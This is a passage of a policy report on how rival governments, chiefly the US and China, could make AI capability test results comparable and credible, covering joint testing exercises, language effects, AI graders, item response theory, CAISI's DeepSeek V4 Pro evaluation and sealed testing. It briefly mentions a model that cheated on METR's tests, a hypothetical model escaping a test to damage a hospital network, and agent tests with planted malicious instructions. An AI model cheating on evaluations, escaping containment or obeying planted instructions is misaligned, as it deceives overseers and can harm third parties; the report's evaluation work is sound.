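Suppose an American declaration reports that a model solved 62 percent of a software-repair suite, and a Chinese declaration reports 55 percent. The American model may be better, but the 7-point gap could also arise if the Chinese testers wrote the instructions in Chinese, chose different programs, or ran the same programs slightly differently. Most of the evidence on language and on differences between testing teams comes from the international network of AI institutes, which has run three joint testing exercises since 2024.

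### One test, several teams

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, ran the exercise as a pilot to learn what goes wrong when several governments run the same test. The benchmarks included GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions whose answers are not in the text. Leading models probably already scored near the maximum on both, but this didn't matter because the pilot was testing procedure.

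| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after joint debugging | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | unchanged | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | unchanged | 82.7% |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first result was 6.5 points lower. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to different token limits and different methods of extracting the final answer from the model's text. A correct solution counts as wrong if the software extracts the wrong part of the text or if the text breaks off before the answer.

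The three teams' scores on SQuAD 2.0 differed because of how they prompted the model, not because of a bug. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, while the American team asked it to reason first and spent extra time improving the prompt. The American score was more than 9 points higher than the British one. The teams responded by reporting how the score varied across prompts, which is more informative than any one of the three scores.

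The GSM8K repair worked because three friendly governments shared their code and logs with each other. A rival that had received only the scores, 89.9% and 96.4%, could not have found the fault and might have suspected Singapore of understating the model's performance.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested models acting as agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the cybersecurity part, in which teams from Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran two unnamed open models on two sets of hacking problems, Cybench and Intercode. The teams first agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Each team then varied some of the conditions.

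One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other barely changed, so a single agreed temperature would have looked neutral but suited one model better. The testers also found that bugs in the simulated computers affected 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the models failed. These tasks could still be solved in other ways, which a stronger model would probably have found, but the bugs may have lowered the scores. The exercise covered only two models and had little statistical power, so it is better evidence that such effects exist than of their usual size.

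This cybersecurity work and most of the 2024 pilot measured capability. SQuAD 2.0 also measured how readily a model invents an answer when there is none.

### One test, several languages

The exercises that dealt with language mostly measured safety behaviour, meaning how a model responds to harmful or risky requests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. Members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Australia's Department of Industry, in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), calls it a test of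 how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

A smaller part of the second exercise measured capability. Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench and on a French set of hacking problems, and Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The network's summary gives no figure for how much the model's hacking skill varied with language, which two governments exchanging capability scores would most want to know.

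The other part of the 2025 exercise returned to safety behaviour and covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that two unnamed agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and an agent normally passed by refusing. In others the request was innocent, but a file or message contained a malicious instruction that the agent should have ignored. The larger model passed 33 to 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46 percent, while the smaller one averaged 23 percent.

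The larger model did better in English than in other languages overall, but the smaller one did not, so no fixed correction, such as adding five points to scores on a Chinese-language test, would have worked for both models.

Some failures came from the translation. The institutes had to translate the simulated tools as well as the tasks, and a name might change in the task but not in the tool the agent used to look it up. The agent could then fail a task it would have completed in English.

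The joint exercises give little evidence about how language affects measured capability. In the 2024 pilot, the American team ran MMMLU, a knowledge test in fourteen languages, and Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team supplied worked examples in English for every question, which may have widened the gap. English and Mandarin are both far better represented in training data than Yoruba, so language probably makes less difference between an American and a Chinese test. It should matter least where a computer checks the result by running code. For the 50 faulty programs, two governments could let each other choose the language of the instructions, since both want to know the model's best performance.

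### When a model marks the answers

Automatic checks can determine whether a program works, but not whether a long written answer is correct or a sequence of actions was safe, so testers often use another AI model to judge these. In the second exercise, human reviewers disagreed with the AI grader in several languages, especially less common ones such as Telugu and Farsi.

In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues compared two grading models with human reviewers. One disagreed with the humans on about 23 percent of tasks on average, ranging from 15 to 36 percent across languages. The other disagreed on about 28 percent, ranging from 23 to 41 percent. In one task, an agent had to transfer money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the graders classified the request as innocent. In others, an agent started on a harmful request, then paused to ask a question. The humans counted that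 as a failure, but some graders passed it because the agent had not finished.

A 23 percent disagreement rate on 156 tasks amounts to about 36 tasks. The errors would cancel out in the total if they were evenly split between wrong passes and wrong failures, but if they all went one way, they would move the score by 23 points, as much as the average difference between the two agents. In most languages the graders were more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin both graders were stricter. Using the same grader for English and Mandarin answers could therefore bias the two scores in opposite directions.

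Human marking is also imperfect, since reviewers sometimes judged the same actions differently. These were safety judgements, which depend on what the marker considers harmful. Grading models may agree with humans more often on whether a chemistry answer is correct, but a declaration that relies on one should still name it and report how often humans overruled it.

### Different tests of the same ability

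Two states might refuse to use the same tasks because each wants to keep its best ones secret. Item response theory, the educational testing method behind Epoch's index, can still put their results on one scale. Epoch applies it to whole suites, but the full method treats each task separately. The simplest version of the full method is Epoch's formula with every slope set to 1. A model then has a 50 percent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, 73 percent if the task is one unit easier and 27 percent if one unit harder.

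Shared tasks help determine the difficulties. Suppose an American and a Chinese suite have some programs in common, and the two governments set the difficulty of those programs at 0. For simplicity, the other programs within each suite are all equally hard.

1. The American model repairs 50 percent of the shared programs, so its ability is 0. It repairs 73 percent of the other American programs, so their difficulty is −1.
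2. The Chinese model repairs 60 percent of the shared programs, so its ability is about 0.4. It repairs 50 percent of the other Chinese programs, so their difficulty is also 0.4.
3. Both suites are now on one scale. The formula predicts that the American model would repair about 40 percent of the Chinese programs, and the Chinese model about 80 percent of the American ones.

A government that compared only the models' scores on their own suites, 73 percent for the American model and 50 percent for the Chinese one, would have concluded that the American model was ahead. But comparing models on shared tasks requires many such tasks. If there were only ten, and the Chinese model repaired six programs and the American model five, the Chinese model's lead would rest on one program.

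Shared models can link scores across test suites as shared tasks do, and Epoch's index uses them this way. This works better than with students, according to *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), because the same models can take every suite. If an open-weight model solved 50 percent of the American programs and 27 percent of the Chinese ones, the Chinese programs would be about one unit harder. Neither state would have to show the other its tasks, but each would have to trust the other's report of the open-weight model's score. A state that reported 12 percent instead of 27 would make its own suite look another unit harder and its best model another unit more able.

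The calculation can be unreliable when few models have taken the tests. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. They found that fitting methods fast enough for large benchmarks could rank models unreliably when there were few models or when their abilities were unevenly spread. Running one model many times does not solve this, because it reduces the noise in that model's results without adding an independent test-taker (*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, 2026).

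The formula also assumes that one ability explains all the results. If one state's suite tests short repairs and the other's tests the redesign of whole systems, a model could be good at one and poor at the other, and no adjustment for difficulty would make the scores comparable. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses a check that two governments could copy. It takes two benchmarks meant to measure the same thing and tests whether one ability estimated from both predicts results on individual tasks better than separate estimates do.

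These comparisons work best with the result for every task, but many developers publish only averages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) links benchmarks by their average scores, and acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight even though the underlying results are the same. A state negotiating which suites to count could do this to give more weight to a test on which its models do well.

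### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The best-known use of this method between rival states is the US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the test in April 2026, after evaluating DeepSeek's earlier models in 2025. CAISI (2026) called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

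CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. The table gives the percentage of tasks that V4 Pro and three American models solved, and CAISI's overall score for each:

| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (estimated) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
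| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 46 | no result | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| | **Overall score** | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

Two of the nine benchmarks are not public. CAISI wrote one of them, PortBench, itself. The model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. The other is the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of visual puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps this set off the internet, although a few outside companies may have seen the tasks. CAISI regards both benchmarks as free of contamination.

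CAISI ran the model on servers it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to check that it had set the model up correctly. For tasks that required tools, it used the same simple harness and token budgets for every model.

CAISI calculated the overall scores by applying the simplest version of item response theory to individual tasks. It gave each of the five fields equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its field. The figure comparing models over time uses 16 benchmarks and 35 models, because older models had been evaluated on older tests. CAISI scaled the scores so that a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task.

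On that scale, V4 Pro was 199 points behind Opus 4.6 and 460 points behind GPT-5.5. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Opus 4.6 came out about six months after GPT-5 and scored some 200 points more, a gain of roughly 33 points a month. At that rate, the score's statistical uncertainty of 28 points equals less than a month of progress. Any serious dispute about the eight-month gap therefore has to be about which tests CAISI chose and how it ran them.

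### DeepSeek's figures and the critics

CAISI contrasted its results with the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, which showed V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. DeepSeek's written claim was more modest. In a passage quoted by Willison, a software blogger, the company conceded that V4 Pro was "marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro" and put it about three to six months behind the leading models. The Council on Foreign Relations also cited this admission in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI and DeepSeek therefore both placed V4 Pro behind the American models, but their estimates of the gap differed by two to five months.

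The most detailed criticism came from the newsletter Interconnects, where Brand and Lambert (2026) argued in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three benchmarks explain the large gap in the overall scores, and questioned each one. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, on V4 Pro and estimated the rest from the formula. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averaged over tasks, which is not the official scoring method.

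CAISI's table supports the first part of that argument. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and nearly matched it on a fifth. The three disputed tests carry half the weight among the nine, because every field counts equally and cyber and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each. The three mathematics tests, on which V4 Pro did well, together carry one fifth. The older benchmarks in the fit may change these proportions somewhat, but a different and equally reasonable choice of weights would have produced a different lag.

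The individual objections are weaker. CAISI scored every model on ARC-AGI-2 the same way, so its method does not obviously put V4 Pro at a disadvantage. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. But the partial run of CTF-Archive-Diamond is a real flaw, because that estimate carries a fifth of the weight.

V4 Pro's private scores may be lower because it had seen public test problems in training. It was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 16 points behind on the private PortBench. But GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, had nearly the same scores as V4 Pro on both. Unless both models had seen the public problems, PortBench may be better at separating strong models from middling ones, which is a good reason to include it.

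Brand and Lambert also objected to the simple harness. Developers train their models to work in richer ones, and the two think a fair comparison would give each model its preferred harness and prompts. That would probably raise every score but not necessarily narrow the gap, since AISI found that newer models gain more from larger token budgets, and GPT-5.5 might have gained the most in this comparison. Brand thinks open models are close to the closed American ones, while Lambert thinks they are further behind.

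CAISI found that the gap was widening, but other measures showed a smaller gap or one that was not widening. According to Brand and Lambert, Epoch's index put it at three to seven months. The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, pointed to Artificial Analysis's index, where the gap had stayed roughly constant. The Decoder also thought CAISI probably had a political agenda. Whether or not it did, Beijing could raise the same suspicion about any test that only Washington can read.

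A similar disagreement followed in July 2026 over GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI did use Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested a third Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They placed it on CAISI's cyber scale using only ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, and reported a wider margin of error than for other models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They could do this because the tasks' difficulty was already known from tests of other models. But the margin accounts only for chance variation on the 41 tasks, not for the possibility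 that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at the one skill they test. Even close partners using the same benchmark can publish figures that differ by more than the stated error: the joint report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report had given 21.4 percent with a standard error of 0.9.

### How other fields made national measurements comparable

Countries with modern economies need their kilograms to match. National metrology institutes, the government laboratories that maintain such standards, test this through key comparisons. Typically, the institutes pass around a metal weight, and each measures it by its own method and submits a value with a stated uncertainty before seeing the other results. The organisers then calculate a reference value and publish how far each institute was from it. An institute that is further away than its stated uncertainty allows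 has made an error or underestimated its uncertainty.

The 2024 pilot worked in much the same way, with Llama in place of the travelling weight. Singapore's first result on GSM8K was 5.7 points from the average of the other two, a gap that would have been worth publishing as a measure of how far to trust Singapore's other scores. Every institute can hold an identical copy of an open-weight model at the same time, which is an advantage over a metal weight, but differences in hardware and numerical precision can still change the model's answers. China and the United States, the two governments that matter most here, already cooperate in this way on physical measurements. Their national metrology institutes both take part in key comparisons, and the American one, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also houses CAISI.

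Nobody has defined a unit of skill at repairing software comparable to the kilogram, whose definition does not depend on any laboratory's equipment. Metrology institutes also have to account for every known source of error, whereas benchmarks are often built without formal notions of validity, reliability or calibration, according to *AI Measurement Science*. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a publication of the American standards institute, make some progress on error by showing how statistical models can separate the sources of variation in a benchmark score and estimate how hard each question is.

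School tests are a closer parallel because they measure ability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs the best-known one, PISA, every few years for 15-year-olds in dozens of countries. Two translators normally translate each question independently, and a third person reconciles their versions. Analysts then use item response theory to look for questions that are much harder in one country than its students' other answers would predict, which often points to a bad translation. They can drop such a question for that country or estimate its difficulty there separately. PISA also keeps some questions secret and reuses them, so that results from different years are on the same scale.

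AI testers could adopt most of this. If every model found one of the 50 programs far harder in Chinese than in English, and the other 49 about equally hard, the translators should recheck that one. But PISA estimates the difficulty of its questions from hundreds of thousands of students, and CAISI had only 35 models. AI testers would also find it harder to keep questions secret, because running a closed model on its developer's servers sends the developer every task, whereas a student who remembers a question can do little with it. A question that separates stronger from weaker 15-year-olds this year will probably still do so in three years, but AI models may have saturated a test suite by then.

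PISA also has rules about who sits the test. Countries must draw a random sample of schools and students, and the organisers report any exception. In 2018 mainland China entered only Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, which are among its richest regions. They came top in reading, mathematics and science, and the published tables named the four regions so that readers would not take them for the whole country. A state that declares a model's score has no comparable duty to explain how that model relates to the others it has built.

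## Who would run the tests

CAISI did not need permission to test DeepSeek V4 Pro because the model's weights are public. But a state's most capable system may be kept on its developer's servers or in a military laboratory, so two rival governments would have to agree on who may test it. Each state could have its own institute test its developers' systems and report the scores. The two governments could also send a joint team to test both sides' systems, or ask a neutral body to do it.

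### The bodies that test advanced AI today

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In the summit statement *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), ten countries and the European Union agreed that each government would ensure outside testing of models developed on its territory and, where it could do so safely, share the results with other countries where the models would be deployed. China had signed the summit's general declaration a day earlier but did not take part in the session that produced this agreement.

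No law obliges a developer to give AISI a model. The institute depends on agreements with companies, which have given it good access, including two successive versions of Mythos Preview.

CAISI also works by agreement. It signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Newer agreements, dated 5 May 2026, let CAISI test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026)).

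The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, describes a weak organisation that has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research, and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

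The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, has a separate role under an executive order of June 2026, EO 14409. National security agencies are building classified tests of AI models' cyber skills under the order. The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to models that exceed a secret threshold, before they release them to selected partners. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

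The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of these bodies. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and hire independent experts to evaluate the model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The office also gained some practical experience in the network's 2025 cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But its powers cover models on the European market, and the act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the ones a rival would most want tested.

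China has several relevant bodies but no obvious equivalent of AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions set up in early 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, is a coalition of universities, state research institutes and laboratories. It has mostly represented China abroad, but some of its members test models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published evaluations of cyber and biological risks, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks. The Cyberspace Administration of China can require a company to submit a public chatbot for assessment before launch, though the assessment largely concerns forbidden content. As far as is publicly known, none of these bodies routinely tests the hacking or biological capabilities of unreleased Chinese models for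 the government.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the institutes but has no power to inspect anyone. AISI, which coordinates the network in 2026, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, Russia and India are not on the list. Even among the network's friendly governments, it is still unsettled what evaluators should share and what they should withhold.

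### Three arrangements compared

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that the two rivals are the United States and China.

| | Each state's own institute | Joint team | Neutral body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the best systems | Good where law or agreements provide it | Only to systems the host offers | Only to systems the host offers |
| Technical skill | High in the US, less proven in China | High, if both send their best testers | Has to be built |
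| Independence | Low | Moderate, since each side watches the other | High, if no state controls staff or money |
| Protection of model weights | Good | Fair, if the model stays on the host's computers | Depends on the body's own security |
| Protection of secret test items | Good | Poor | Fair, but one leak exposes everything |
| Speed | Weeks | Months | Years to set up, then weeks |
| Acceptability | Highest in both capitals | Possible for a few agreed tests | Very low in Washington, uncertain in Beijing |

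### Each state tests its own developers

A national institute can test an unreleased model under domestic secrecy rules without its questions leaving the country. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the American company Scale AI developed with CAISI. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the answers could help someone make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which averaged about 50 percent, and the best scored roughly 67 percent. Scale did not release the questions, to keep them out of models' training data.

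The arrangement's weakness is that a rival has only the institute's word for the result. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the American system from inside the country. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, because they take no money from the developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

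That would make the tests more independent of the AI companies and of the NSA, but a Chinese official would hardly treat a laboratory under contract to the Pentagon as independent of the American government. An institute could earn some trust abroad by publishing its methods and results for years, so that outsiders could check its figures by rerunning its tests on public models. CAISI's reports on Chinese models allowed this kind of scrutiny, as the detailed criticism of them showed. Its silence since then has made any future American declaration harder to believe.

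Classification is another difficulty. If the most relevant American cyber score comes from a secret test with a secret threshold, Washington would have to either declassify part of the test or declare only whether a model scored above or below a threshold Beijing didn't know.

### Joint teams

The United States and the United Kingdom agreed in April 2024 to test AI models together. Their AI safety institutes published results from pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. The institutes worked in parallel, each with its own tasks, and then compared findings. The American institute, for instance, ran o1 on 40 public hacking problems from Cybench. The model solved 45 percent of them, while the best comparison model solved 35 percent. Both institutes stressed that their time and resources had been limited.

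OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers, tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other's testers. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but also made more errors.

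All these models were already on sale, and the exercise tested conduct, such as flattery and willingness to help with misuse, more than skill. Neither company saw the other's parameters. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service, but said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests. An exception for testing can therefore survive a commercial dispute, at least between two companies in the same city.

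Sharing results from unreleased models is harder, even among allies. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted the two institutes' information by the risk of passing it to the wider network. She thought they should share evaluation standards by default. She placed results from pre-release tests in a grey area once the model was public, but before release she classed them as "high trust" information to withhold from the network, though an institute might still give them to a close ally. Developers who feared leaks might stop cooperating, and a leaked result could point a competitor towards research it had not thought promising. These reasons for withholding results apply more strongly to a rival government than to network members such as Kenya or Australia.

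A joint team would also see the model's work. In the sample declaration for the invented Model K, the common conditions allow 250 attempts of up to 10 million tokens each, for a total of up to 2.5 billion. Much of that would be text the model re-reads, but the rest would be worked solutions that a rival could train on, as it could with full logs. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that a White House memo had accused Chinese actors of copying American models in this way on an industrial scale, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the practice.

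Two governments could avoid most of these drawbacks by testing older or published models together, as a calibration exercise like the nuclear explosions of 1988. They would learn how much the results of their methods differ, but not how capable the other side's newest system is.

Tests of AI systems' hacking skills reached real computer systems several times in 2026, and a joint test could do the same. If an American model escaped from a test that Chinese engineers had helped set up and damaged a hospital's network in a third country, the hospital could blame the model's developer, the state that hosted the test or the people who wrote the test harness. Under the general law of state responsibility, an injured state can hold each government responsible for a wrongful act they committed together, but that law doesn't specify how the governments should divide the compensation. Individual testers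 might also face prosecution under computer crime laws.

Disputes over liability have delayed security cooperation before. American and Russian negotiators spent years arguing over who would be liable for accidents in a programme to dispose of surplus plutonium. For AI tests, it would make sense for the host state to pay claims from outsiders, because it controls the network connection. It would also make sense for both governments to waive claims against each other's staff, except for deliberate harm. They would have to settle this before the first test.

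### A neutral body

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is one example such a body could follow. It sends inspection samples to at least two laboratories it has approved, which must pass regular proficiency tests to keep their approval. There are approved laboratories in both China and the United States. An AI body could likewise rely on national institutes, after checking that each can find the known abilities of a practice model.

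Handing over an AI model for testing is riskier than handing over a chemical sample. A laboratory uses up part of the sample, and what remains is of little value to a thief. Anyone who copies a model's parameters has the whole system permanently. A neutral body that held several states' best models and the secret test questions would be a major target for espionage. The body could test the models on their developers' servers instead, but then the developers would see the questions.

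An international testing body would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more than international organisations do. Setting it up could also take years. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began work four years after states signed its treaty. At the recent pace, Epoch's index of AI capabilities would rise 56 points in four years, more than three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

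No existing body qualifies. The international network includes the United States and excludes China. In July 2025 Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, but Washington would be unlikely to regard it as neutral. Singapore is a more plausible host, though it could not make the American or Chinese government hand over a model. Its institute has helped lead the network's exercises, and in 2025 the country brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research.

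### Testing without seeing the model or the questions

To get around this problem, engineers have worked on a method where a sealed computer runs the test and neither side sees what the other put in.

The first is a cryptographic commitment. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single parameter of a model changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file. A state can give its rival the fingerprint of its model before the test without revealing the model. The tester does the same with its questions, first adding random characters so that the other side can't check guesses about them.

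The second is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. A sealed test would go roughly like this:

1. The two governments exchange fingerprints of the model and the questions.
2. Both read the code of the testing program and approve it.
3. The processor signs a statement of exactly which program it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This step is called attestation.
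4. Each government checks the statement and sends its encrypted file, which only that processor can open.
5. The program compares the files with their fingerprints, runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

The fingerprint proves which file the machine tested, though not that the state had no better one.

Even a testing program designed to leak the model could not reveal a useful part of it through the score. If the program reports only how many of 50 tasks the model solved, there are 51 possible scores, so the result carries less than 6 bits of information. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, contains 8 trillion bits.

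The technique works in demonstrations. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran an early trial with AISI and Anthropic on Nvidia processors that support confidential computing. The trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in for a secret model. Encryption slows such processors only slightly when they run large models, so the slowdown is not the main obstacle.

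Physical security is a bigger problem. In October 2025 American researchers showed that someone with physical access to the machine could extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. With a stolen key, a host could fake the signed statement in step 3 and read everything. Two hostile governments would need to keep the machine where neither could be alone with it, perhaps in a third country under guards from both.

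They would also have to trust the manufacturer. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied the allegation. Beijing would presumably want to inspect any American processor that would hold its best model.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a state prove mathematically that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given result, without revealing the model or relying on trusted hardware. But the computation is far too slow for long tests. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their zkLLM method needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. If each proof covered 2,000 tokens, a single attempt of 10 million tokens would need 5,000 proofs, which at 15 minutes each would take one machine about 52 days. The leading models are probably much larger.

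Neither technique lets testers read the transcripts. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that it had cheated, and Singapore's team found its own error on GSM8K by comparing logs with the other teams. A sealed test would hide both kinds of problem. The governments could put a grading model inside the machine, but model graders disagreed with human reviewers on about a quarter of the tasks in the network's exercise. Testers also could not improve the harness by studying the model's failures, so a sealed score would probably understate the model's ability.

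For these reasons sealed testing suits written questions and programs that a computer can check. A simulated attack on a company network, with dozens of machines and long runs, is much harder to seal. Arms controllers faced a similar problem between 1996 and 2002, when the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment that would measure plutonium behind a barrier and show inspectors only a red or green light. Prototypes worked, but the three parties never put the system into service.

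### What Washington and Beijing would accept

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported after the Shenzhen summit. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected central control of AI by international bodies. The objection is partly reasonable when applied to a neutral tester. A body with the right to test models before release could end up deciding which ones developers may release, and its delays would hurt companies that comply more than a government that hides its work. It could also fail to protect American secrets while the United States is ahead.

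It is much weaker against an exchange of scores that each state measures for itself, because such an exchange doesn't stop anyone from building or selling anything. Critics could fairly reply, though, that a future limit would first need an agreed measurement. Trump's position has also changed, and in November he promised joint guardrails with Xi.

Chinese officials have their own reasons for suspicion. At the Geneva talks in 2024, according to people who attended, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap. This is an American account of Chinese thinking, but the suspicion is understandable. Washington restricts advanced chip sales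 to China to slow its AI, and a declared score would help American officials judge whether the restrictions were working.

China also has less to gain from joint tests of published models, since CAISI can already download the leading Chinese ones. American companies keep their best models on their own servers, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access from China. Chinese testers would want supervised access to a closed American model, which Washington would be reluctant to grant while it accuses Chinese actors of copying such models.

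Self-testing is therefore the only arrangement both governments could plausibly accept soon, but it is also the least believable. They could make it more credible by testing a few published models in parallel, starting with one American and one Chinese, and exchanging complete logs. Neither side would expose a secret model, and each would learn how carefully the other works. Paul Triolo suggested to VOA that technical staff at existing safety institutes could run the new incident channel. The same people could run these tests. Beijing would first have to decide which of its institutions speaks for the government, and Washington would have to settle who is in charge of CAISI.

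## Showing that the declared system is the most capable one

Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declaration of its nuclear material is correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the material Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the war they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at a site they had been visiting.

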